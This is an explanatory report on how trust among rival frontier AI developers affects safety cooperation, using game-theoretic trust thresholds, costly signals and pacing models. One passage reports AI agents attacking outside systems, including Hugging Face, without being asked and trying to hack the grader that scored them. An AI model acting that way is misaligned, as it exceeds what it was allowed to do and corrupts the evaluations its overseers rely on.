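# Trust and mistrust among frontier AI developers as a condition for safety cooperation

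## What does trust between rival AI developers mean?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok), which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. They sell similar products and are close in capability. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reposted on the forum LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

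*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, explains why rival AI developers have a reason to cooperate. Careful development takes time because a company has to test its systems, study their effects and sometimes delay a release or drop a project. If one company cuts that work to move faster, it gains on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut too. If they all do so, the companies end up in roughly the order they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. In models of this problem, to defect is to fail to keep to the careful conduct that cooperation requires.

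Companies that cooperate in this way can stop competing on how little they spend on safety and still compete on research and products. A price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but customers benefit, and antitrust law exists to protect that sort of competition. A race to the bottom on safety seems more like pollution, which harms the public. The argument assumes that being first is at least moderately valuable, which Askell and colleagues admit may not be true. If latecomers do just as well, companies have little reason to skimp on safety to move faster.

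### Trust as a probability

Askell and colleagues model the problem as a game between two companies, each of which either cooperates or defects. They represent trust as *p*, the probability the first company assigns to the second cooperating. The payoffs determine the trust threshold, the level *p* must reach before cooperating is the better choice.

Political scientists had already applied this idea to states. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) sets out a theory of how mistrustful states can reassure one another. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. This is close to *p*, but it concerns what the other side wants, while *p* concerns what it will do, and a rival can want to reciprocate and still fail to. A company deciding whether to hold back a model cares about what its rival will do, so it is more useful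 to define trust more broadly, as one developer's estimate of the probability that a rival will cooperate if the developer itself cooperates.

When companies move in turn, Askell and colleagues note, the first company has more incentive to cooperate the more likely its rival is to match its restraint, and the more likely the rival is to stop cooperating if the first company stops. If a rival has to slow down anyway because it cannot get enough chips, other companies can predict its slowness with great confidence, but that gives them little reason to slow down themselves.

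### Trustworthiness, liking and self-interest

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the party being trusted. Between developers, a trustworthy rival is one that would in fact cooperate, whatever others believe about it. A developer can have good evidence for trusting a rival that then defects. Mistaken mistrust is harder to notice. Two developers that would both have kept to a delay may race anyway because neither could tell this about the other, and the race will then seem to confirm their suspicions.

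Trusting a rival is separate from liking it. The philosopher Annette Baier tied trust to goodwill, arguing that a person who lets us down can betray us, whereas a broken alarm clock only disappoints. Her critics reply that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and for companies the critics seem to be right. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) recounts how Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, refused to hold hands for a group photo with India's prime minister. Yet their companies had tested each other's models the year before, and in September 2026 Altman publicly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Dislike can lower trust, but only by changing how each side expects the other to behave.

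Reliance on a rival's self-interest comes much closer to trust, and the political theorist Russell Hardin thought that one kind of it, which he called encapsulated interest, was trust. He reasoned that you value the continuation of our relationship, so you have reasons of your own to take my interests into account, and my interests become part of yours. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces the passage in its terminology database.

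Much of the reliance between AI companies falls short of trust. In May 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic, after growing 80-fold in a single quarter, was renting Elon Musk's data center. To sign a lease, Anthropic only needs to think that Musk wants the rent, not that he cares about its interests. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a common view that counting on someone to act selfishly is not trusting them, however sure you are that they will. The philosopher Katherine Hawley says the difference between trust and reliance is commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you always eat the leftovers, you rely on the colleague, but nobody promised you anything. By Hawley's test, a company short of chips that counts on a rival's wish for rent is relying on the rival, not trusting it.

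Encapsulated interest also has a known weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He looks after enough of their interests to make them stay, but ignores the one they don't know he is violating. The same problem could easily arise between developers. A rival that wants a safety agreement to continue has good reason to honour the parts its partners can check, such as release dates, but much less reason to honour the parts they can't, such as what it trains and uses internally.

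Philosophers would class *p* as a "risk-assessment" view of trust and object, fairly, that it blurs the line between trust and mere reliance. This does little harm to a company deciding whether to take a chance on a rival, as long as the company keeps checking what its estimate is based on. An estimate based on the rival's commercial interest is reliable only while that interest lasts, and commercial interests in this industry change within months.

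### Intentions, competence and the ability to keep a promise

A company can doubt a rival's cooperation for different reasons, one of which is that the rival may not intend to cooperate. In a memo that leaked in early March 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon and Anthropic did not, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "an example of who they really are", as Goldman reports. That is a judgement about OpenAI's intentions, which better test results from the company would not have addressed.

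Trusting a rival's competence is different from trusting its intentions. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused catastrophic damage. This concern is about OpenAI's control over its systems, whatever its intentions. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can even defect without deciding to, by failing to foresee the results of investing too little in safety.

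The last kind of doubt is whether a company can bind its future self, and Anthropic is an example. It wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to set out what it must do about safety as its models grow more capable. Early in 2026 it revised the policy. Goldman reports that Anthropic would no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a new model just because it did not yet know how to make that model safe. Even if everyone who wrote the original promise was sincere, the company was still free to rewrite it.

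A developer's doubts about a rival's intentions, ability and reliability compound. Suppose it thinks the rival is 90 percent likely to want to cooperate, 90 percent likely to be able to if it wants to, and 90 percent likely to stick to the plan if both are true. Its trust that the rival will cooperate is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a company could be fairly sure of a rival's sincerity and still decline to take a large risk on its cooperation.

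### A ladder of safety cooperation

Safety cooperation means steps to lower AI risk that rivals take jointly or on the understanding that others will match them. How much trust a company needs to take such a step depends heavily on its exposure, meaning what it would lose if it cooperated and its rival did not. Exposure varies greatly between steps, which can be roughly ranked from least exposed to most.

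1. Sharing threat information, for example about how criminals try to misuse AI models. A company that shares and gets nothing back has lost little beyond staff time, and it might have published some of the material anyway.
2. Testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The rival learns where a model fails and can embarrass its maker, but it does not see how the company built the model.
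3. Opening to outside inspectors. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's work, who would look at training processes as well as finished models. The precedent Amodei gives is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. A company that opens up alone risks leaks, and it exposes its faults while its rivals' faults stay hidden.
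4. Matching delays, where each company holds back a model for a limited time on the understanding that others will do likewise. The loss is lead time. If the gap between two rivals is three months, six unmatched weeks use up nearly half of it.
5. A joint slowdown, in which the leading companies hold down the pace of progress together until safety work catches up. The loss has no fixed limit, and a company that cheats could be well ahead before anyone notices.

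So far, companies have delayed training one at a time. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, as Kahn (2026) reported, and Anthropic has since put off the start of its next model. After an earlier, temporary slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. A global slowdown would require still more. Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development in June 2026 and named two conditions for it, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The leading labs would all need to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

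The order is approximate. A front-runner has more to lose from a delay than a trailing company does, because it gives up its lead. A company with something to hide may well fear an inspector more than a two-week pause.

### Inferring trust from conduct

No known survey asks the frontier developers how far they trust one another, and the answers would be hard to believe, since a company that wants goodwill or sympathy has reasons to slant them. Observers therefore have to infer trust from conduct. If a company takes a step that would hurt it badly were its rivals to defect, it probably thinks they won't. The higher the step is on the ladder, the stronger that inference.

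A company's conduct can be a misleading sign of whether it trusts its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, then become much more interested in the practice. If careful conduct wins recruits and customers, a company may adopt it without trusting its rivals. Companies that do trust one another may still hold back from cooperating for legal reasons, since Amodei says some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult without government support.

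Developers have reason to be more cautious about what rivals say than about what they do. A statement is cheap talk if an insincere speaker could make it as easily as a sincere one. On September 12, 2026, the day Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared, Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). By that night the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had also agreed, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. A chief executive with no intention of slowing down could have written Altman's sentence just as easily, so on its own it should barely change a rival's estimate. Altman also promised that OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators with employee-like access. That promise should count for somewhat more, because people can check later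 whether OpenAI kept it.

A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would be less willing to take than a sincere one. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applies this to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral steps to disengage from Europe persuaded American sceptics because an expansionist leader would not have taken them. Rivals therefore learn nothing about a company's sincerity from an expensive act that an insincere company would have taken just as readily.

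CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a somewhat looser definition, under which the sender pays a price for backing down, and sorts the costs by when they fall:

- "Tying hands" means making a public commitment that is embarrassing to abandon. Altman's promise about evaluators is one.
- Sunk costs are priced in from the start.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with sustained verification.
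- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can win them back over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

Anthropic's latest delay is mostly a sunk cost, a sacrifice the company can't recover. It delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), it will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that advance capabilities to projects that include alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The delay is a real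 signal that Anthropic cares about more than winning, because a company that cared only about winning would have been reluctant to give up six weeks in so close a race.

It is less clear how strong a signal the November delay is. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. If Anthropic would have lost the six weeks anyway, the delay is weak evidence of its sincerity. How rivals read a signal also depends on context, one of the problems that *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slower pace, and a leader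 that asks everyone to slow down is also asking to keep its lead. The November delay is harder to explain as an attempt to keep that lead, since it held back only Anthropic.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* also discusses "fakeability", or how hard it is to send a signal without performing the act behind it. Outsiders cannot easily see when a company starts a training run. Until someone independent confirms the dates, rivals have to take Anthropic's word for the delay, so the signal depends on some of the trust it is supposed to build.

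## How confident must a developer be that rivals will reciprocate?

A company deciding whether to hold back has to weigh the chance that its rivals will do the same against what it would gain or lose in each case. For either company, the two-player game that Askell and colleagues describe can end in four ways, and a letter stands for how much the company values each of them:

- *a*: both companies cooperate.
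- *b*: it cooperates and its rival defects.
- *c*: it defects and its rival cooperates.
- *d*: both defect.

Let *p* be the company's trust in its rival. If the company cooperates, it gets *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise, so cooperating is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average. Defecting is worth *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Cooperating is worth more when

*p* × (*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*) × (*d* − *b*)

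The difference *a* − *c* is what the company gains by matching a careful rival instead of exploiting it. The difference *d* − *b* is its exposure, measured against racing along with its rival. Solving for *p* gives the trust threshold:

trust threshold = (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

This works as long as both differences are positive. If a company's exposure is twice what it would gain by reciprocating, it has to think its rival is at least twice as likely to cooperate as to defect, which means putting the chance of cooperation at about 67 percent or higher.

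### What moves the threshold

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more attractive. High trust means a higher *p*. The other four change the payoffs: shared upside (a higher *a*), low exposure (a higher *b*), low advantage (a lower *c*) and shared downside (a lower *d*).

Take a company with *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4. The numbers are invented, but the order is plausible for a developer that cares about safety. It would most like everyone to be careful, it would rather race alone than race against a rival, and it would least like to be careful while a rival pulls ahead. Changing one payoff at a time moves its threshold as follows:

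| Case | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| More shared upside | 12 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Less exposure | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Less advantage from defecting alone | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Worse shared downside | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.50 |
| More advantage from defecting alone | 10 | 0 | 11 | 4 | No level is enough |

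A company that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to cooperate would race in the starting case but hold back in each of the next four, even though its opinion of the rival doesn't change.

Outsiders can change some of these payoffs. Customers who pay extra for safe products raise *a* and *b*, as Askell and colleagues point out, and fines for unsafe releases lower *c* and *d*.

Believing that AI is dangerous lowers the threshold only if the company thinks its own models could cause a disaster. Suppose it believes that racing by anyone adds a risk equivalent to a loss of 2. Someone is racing in three of the four outcomes, so *b*, *c* and *d* all fall by 2. The company's exposure stays at 4, because if its rival races, it bears the added risk whether or not it races too. But its gain from reciprocating rises from 2 to 4, because racing alone is now worth less, and the threshold drops to 0.50.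 If the company fears only its rival's systems, *b* and *d* fall but *c* doesn't, and the threshold stays at 0.67.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The last row of the table is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. With *c* = 11, a company gains more by exploiting a careful rival than by matching it, so it would defect even if it were certain the rival would cooperate. The formula gives a required confidence of 1.33, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The other rows are stag hunts, in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is best if it does not. Enough trust can make cooperation the best choice in a stag hunt, but not in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma.

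Whether trust matters therefore depends on whether developers prefer *a* to *c*. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes some suggestive evidence from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would back a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that it "would be better for the world". If both men meant it, their companies are in a stag hunt, but neither statement committed them to anything.

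Writers on competition between states mostly model it as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as no race, racing alone, a race by both sides, and staying out alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes a similar view of the United States and China. It argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to overwhelm rival militaries, could bring war, loss of control over the system, or the end of checks and balances at home, so each state would rather that neither built it. This applies only partly to companies, because a company that gets ahead gains customers and revenue along the way and probably doesn't expect a military strike.

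A race may not even involve a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which, each round, an unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe player earns 1 and 0.6 respectively. Unsafe play always earns the player more, and two unsafe players also earn more than two safe ones. However, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 each before accounting for that risk. The safe pair does better only if the risk is above about 13 percent. Below that level, two self-interested players have no reason to want an agreement.

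*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to join a moratorium. The leading country will pause alongside its rival only if a catastrophe would be bad enough, and how bad depends on how likely racing is to cause one. If the assumed chance falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the catastrophe has to be roughly ten times as bad. This threshold is lower when the leader is less likely to lose the race, because a country that will probably win anyway gains little by cheating. Askell and colleagues likewise expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close, which is a problem for an industry whose leaders are a few months apart.

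These payoffs are all for a single decision or a single race. Companies that meet repeatedly can punish a defector later, which can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. However, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that such restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can hide their progress.

### More than one rival

There are more than two frontier developers, and each additional rival raises how much a company must trust each of them. Suppose there are four developers with the payoffs of the starting case, and a single defector would ruin the arrangement. Each company then needs to be 67 percent sure that all three of its rivals will cooperate. If the rivals decide independently, it must be about 87 percent sure of each one, because 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 is roughly 0.67.

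That standard is demanding. A developer that is 90 percent confident in each of a rival's intentions, ability and reliability has a trust of 0.73 in that rival, which is enough when there is only one. But the chance that three such rivals all cooperate is only about 39 percent.

However, rivals' decisions are probably correlated rather than independent. Rival developers face the same regulators, read about the same accidents, and watch each other. One company's defection gives the others a reason to defect, and a government that forces one to slow down will probably force the rest to do so. This correlation reduces the trust a developer needs in each rival. In the extreme case, where the three would either all cooperate or all defect, trust of 0.67 in each is enough.

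Rivals' decisions could also be negatively correlated, since a third company has more to gain by racing once two others have slowed. At worst, a developer would need a trust of about 0.89 in each rival. The required trust can therefore fall anywhere between 0.67 and 0.89 depending on the correlation, and a developer that assesses its rivals one by one won't know which value applies.

The confidence required also depends on whether a single defection would end the arrangement. If the arrangement survived as long as two of the three rivals kept to it, and the rivals acted independently, a developer would need only about 0.61 confidence in each. The arrangement might survive if the defector were a year behind, but this is much less likely if the defector were one of the leaders.

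### When more trust makes a company less careful

More trust doesn't always help. Suppose *a* = 6, *b* = 4, *c* = 8 and *d* = 1. A company with these payoffs would race if it expected its rival to hold back, but would hold back if it expected its rival to race, because it thinks a race by both would be too dangerous. Cooperating is worth 4 + 2*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 7*p*, so cooperating is better only while *p* is below 0.6. If its rival publishes an impressive safety plan and *p* rises to 0.8, the company will race.

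Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Askell and colleagues mention it only in footnotes, as an exception to the rule that more trust means more cooperation, but it may deserve more attention. A developer could easily come to think that the field already has enough careful companies and that one more fast one would do no great harm. Reassuring such a company that its rivals will be careful is a mistake. Lowering *c*, its payoff from defecting while others cooperate, changes its mind, for instance through liability for what its models do.

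### Raising trust with a small step

If trust is too low, a company can try to raise it, and Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance describes how. Yoder and Haynes, two political scientists who tested the theory in a laboratory, lay out a version with two kinds of player. A trustworthy player values mutual cooperation at 2, exploiting the other player at 1, mutual defection at 0 and being exploited at −1. An untrustworthy player values exploiting the other at 2 and mutual cooperation at 1, with the other payoffs unchanged. It is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma and does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Each player knows its own kind but not the other's.

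In a single round, a trustworthy player with these payoffs has a threshold of 0.5 for cooperating. If its trust is only 0.2, meaning it thinks there is a one in five chance that the other player is trustworthy, it would defect even if the other player were trustworthy.

Adding a first round with payoffs half as large can reveal which players are trustworthy. If trustworthy players cooperate in it and untrustworthy ones don't, two trustworthy players will recognize each other and cooperate in the main round. A trustworthy player that cooperates in the first round has a one in five chance of earning 1 now and 2 later, and a four in five chance of losing 0.5, for an average gain of 0.2. If it defects, it has a one in five chance of earning 0.5 and then nothing, because its partner now thinks it is untrustworthy. That averages 0.1, so it cooperates.

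An untrustworthy player, by contrast, does better by defecting at once. If it fakes a friendly opening, it has a one in five chance of earning 0.5 now and then 2 by betraying its partner in the main round, and a four in five chance of losing 0.5, for an average of 0.1. If it defects at once, it has a one in five chance of earning 1, for an average of 0.2. Both players lose the same amount when someone exploits them, but only the untrustworthy one gives up a chance to exploit its partner when it cooperates.

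The first step must be large enough that untrustworthy players won't fake it and small enough that trustworthy ones will risk it. With trust of 0.2, it must be worth between 0.4 and 0.67 of the main round. Kydd claims that a suitable size always exists, however low trust is initially. That is true in this model, but the range can become very narrow. With trust of 0.05, the first step must be worth between 0.10 and 0.11 of the main round, and a real company, which doesn't know its rivals' payoffs, could hardly be that precise.

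People also reassure each other less well than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, paired 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and told each player the chance that the partner was trustworthy: a third, a half or two thirds. First-round stakes ranged from a fifth to twice those of the second round. Higher stakes did make opening cooperation a better sign of trustworthiness. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative opening moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the opening stakes were in the middle.

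Even with high initial trust and the best-sized first step, only 54 percent of trustworthy pairs ended up cooperating. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate, even with first steps of a sensible size. Where opening with cooperation was the rational choice, trustworthy players defected 43 percent of the time, which cost them money. In one high-trust condition, opening with cooperation earned $0.91 on average, compared with $0.65 for opening with defection. Players who defected in these situations guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, versus 79 percent for cooperators.

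Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that executives may well play better than students. But if executives behave like the students, a developer whose trust is just above its threshold may race anyway, so cooperation would require more trust than the formula gives.

For AI companies, this makes a short matched delay a better first step than sharing threat information, which a company that only wants to win would do just as willingly. The theory also assumes that a player's type stays fixed from the first round to the second, but a developer that cooperates in the first can change its leadership, investors or policy before the second, more important one.

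### Where the two-company model is too simple

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats cooperation as all or nothing, although companies can invest more or less in safety. Suppose the two companies in the starting case agree to hold back half as much, and that this halves every gain and loss relative to a full race. The payoffs become *a* = 7, *b* = 2, *c* = 6 and *d* = 4, and the threshold is still 0.67. In this example, partial cooperation requires as much trust as full cooperation, but a company that misjudges its rival loses only half as much.

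Small steps toward cooperation require less trust than large ones only if they reduce a developer's potential losses more than they reduce the benefits. They might do so, because the first weeks of extra testing probably catch the worst faults, and a developer with a lead of several months can absorb a few weeks' delay without much harm. If so, a developer that wouldn't trust its rivals to match a year-long slowdown could sensibly trust them to match a month-long one.

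The model also assumes that companies defect on purpose and that each can see what the other has done. Suppose instead that a rival that intends to cooperate still has a 10 percent chance of falling short. A company with a threshold of 0.67 then has to be about 74 percent sure that the rival intends to cooperate. If the agreement is vague, such as a promise to test models "adequately", there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, so neither company knows when to respond.

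The main caveat is that trust depends partly on payoffs. Suppose a new law makes defecting alone less profitable, lowering *c* from 8 to 5. A company's threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.44. The law also gives its rival less reason to defect, so the company should raise its estimate of *p* as well.

Mistrust can also reinforce itself. If a company visibly loses trust in its rival, the rival should expect less cooperation and trust it less in return. Askell and colleagues draw on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work to suggest some forgiveness, so that one error or misreading doesn't start a spiral. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit, as models like theirs often do, can be self-fulfilling. A developer that assumes its rivals are pure profit-seekers will set *p*, the probability that they cooperate, low and race, and its rivals will then see it behave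 like a pure profit-seeker.

### The payoffs nobody has measured

Nobody has measured *a*, *b*, *c* or *d* for a real developer. The papers in this field assume values for them, so their conclusions about how confident a developer must be depend on those assumptions.

The confidence needed can vary widely with the payoffs, as two examples about states in *The Manhattan Trap* show. The first is a stag hunt that gives each state 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone (following the paper's verbal description of the game). With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will cooperate, even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat. The second example is an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent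 chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build, even though it is 80 percent sure that China would hold back. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure.

The paper argues that the stakes determine how much trust a developer needs, with less required as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens. This holds only if the other payoffs stay fixed. If *a* rises from 10 to 20 in the starting case and *c* rises from 8 to 18, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by 16 points instead of 6. The threshold is still 0.67, because the reward for exploiting a careful rival has also grown by 10 points.

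In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh derive payoffs from assumptions about profit and danger. Two firms race until they stop, but a firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In the model, trust is the chance that a rival is rational, which is closer to Kydd's idea of trust than to *p*. In their illustrative case, racing brings disaster after one unit of time on average, and a firm takes two units on average to notice that its rival has stopped. Stopping together is worth 10, and racing for ever is worth about 1.2. With these values, the firms always race to disaster if trust is below roughly 9 percent.

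Above that level, the firms may still race. A firm can believe that its rival is sensible and still expect it to keep racing, because the rival expects the same of the firm. In the example, this outcome remains possible until trust reaches about 17 percent, when a firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever. These figures are low because the example assumes that a race almost certainly ends in ruin. A developer that thinks the danger is small or distant would need far more trust to stop.

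*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses arms-control-style agreements between states, lists the inputs that a model of this kind needs. They include how much better winning is than cooperating, the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and the chance that the first side to defect goes on to win. For companies, all of these are disputed. Nobody outside a developer knows what a three-month lead is worth to it in customers and recruits. Estimates of catastrophic risk differ enormously, and a company might not count the full harm. Askell and colleagues note that a company may give the worst disasters too little weight if it can't pay for damage beyond a certain amount. For example, it might treat an accident that costs the public a trillion dollars as no worse than its own bankruptcy.

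Each developer could estimate its own payoffs, at least roughly, from how past delays and early releases affected its sales, and could do so better than any outsider. But it has good reason not to publish these estimates, because they would show rivals how tempted it is to defect. A company that did publish could also report a lower *c* to seem trustworthy.

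## What changes when rivals race for years and can watch each other?

The trust threshold applies to a single decision, but frontier developers repeatedly decide how fast to go, and each can see some of what the others have done.

A company with *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 11 and *d* = 4 faces a prisoner's dilemma in a single round. If the two companies play repeatedly and each picks a plan for the whole series, it can either race in every round or hold back until its rival races and then race for good. Game theorists call the second plan a grim trigger.

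The earnings from each plan depend on how much weight a company gives the next round compared with the current one. That weight reflects the company's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. With a weight of 0.8, two companies that both follow the grim trigger earn an average of 10 per round. A company that races against a grim trigger earns 11 once and 4 in every later round, which averages 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.4. The other company earns 0 once and then 4, which averages 3.2, while two companies that both race average 4.

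With these averages as the new payoffs, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is (4 − 3.2) / ((10 − 5.4) + (4 − 3.2)), or about 15 percent. A company that no amount of trust could persuade to be careful needs very little trust once it expects many more rounds. But it now has to believe something different, that its rival will start carefully and then respond to what it sees.

The effect shrinks quickly as companies give later rounds less weight. At a weight of 0.5 the threshold is 44 percent, at 0.2 it is 89 percent, and below about 0.14 no level is enough. A company gives later rounds little weight if it expects the race to end soon. If both companies know which round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A developer convinced that its next model will settle the race has much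 the same incentive to defect.

### A race against the pace of safety work

Real developers don't take turns, and the danger doesn't wait until the end. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that compete continuously, with a risk of disaster along the way. The model has four parts:

- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total of its past speed.
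- Safety, which stands for the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. A racing firm therefore pulls ahead of safety at the rate 1 − *g*.
- There is no risk while the more capable firm is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm is ahead, disaster can strike at any moment. The rate at which it strikes, called the hazard, stays level or rises as the firm gets further ahead. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
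- Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at the rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at the rate β. α is larger than β, so both firms profit from advancing together. Firms discount future profits at the rate *r*.

Pacing here means moving at speed *g*, exactly level with safety. A firm that paces instead of racing gives up 1 − *g* units of capability per unit of time, which costs it (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. If its rival paces too, it regains (1 − *g*)β, so the net cost to each firm is (1 − *g*)(α − β). The benefit is avoiding the hazard.

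These two costs divide the model into three regions. Fudenberg and Koh determine which region a race falls in by using an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line exactly as bad as it is under the real hazard, which may rise. In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
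|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing; lasting joint pacing fails |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing; racing regardless of the rival fails |

When the hazard is low, each firm earns more if both race than if both pace themselves, so trust wouldn't make them better off. When it is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival will never slow. The outcome depends on what each firm believes about the other only when the hazard is between these levels. The width of that middle region is (1 − *g*)β, so it depends on how much a rival's progress hurts, and two firms that didn't compete for customers would have no need to trust each other.

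The firms in this model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

### How much trust the middle region requires

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. One firm starts with a capability of 0.20, equal to the level of safety, and its rival starts at 0.10. If the leader slows to the pace of safety while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

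Suppose the rival then keeps racing, and the leader goes back to racing as well. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, only about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. If the rival instead paces once it has caught up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370, about 7 percent more than racing from the start.

Under the threshold formula from the one-shot game, the leader risks 0.0052 to gain 0.0251, so it should slow down if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance that its rival will pace after catching up. This threshold is low because the experiment is brief and reversible. At a constant hazard of 1.0, the leader would need no trust to slow down. The threshold would be 46 percent at 0.8 and 69 percent at 0.75. Below about 0.70, the leader would keep its lead and race even if it were certain that its rival would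 pace.

In this pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level, and nobody treats that as defection. The slowdown that lasts in the model requires the leader to give up its lead, whereas critics such as Karpf have complained that a leader who asks everyone to slow down is asking to stay in front.

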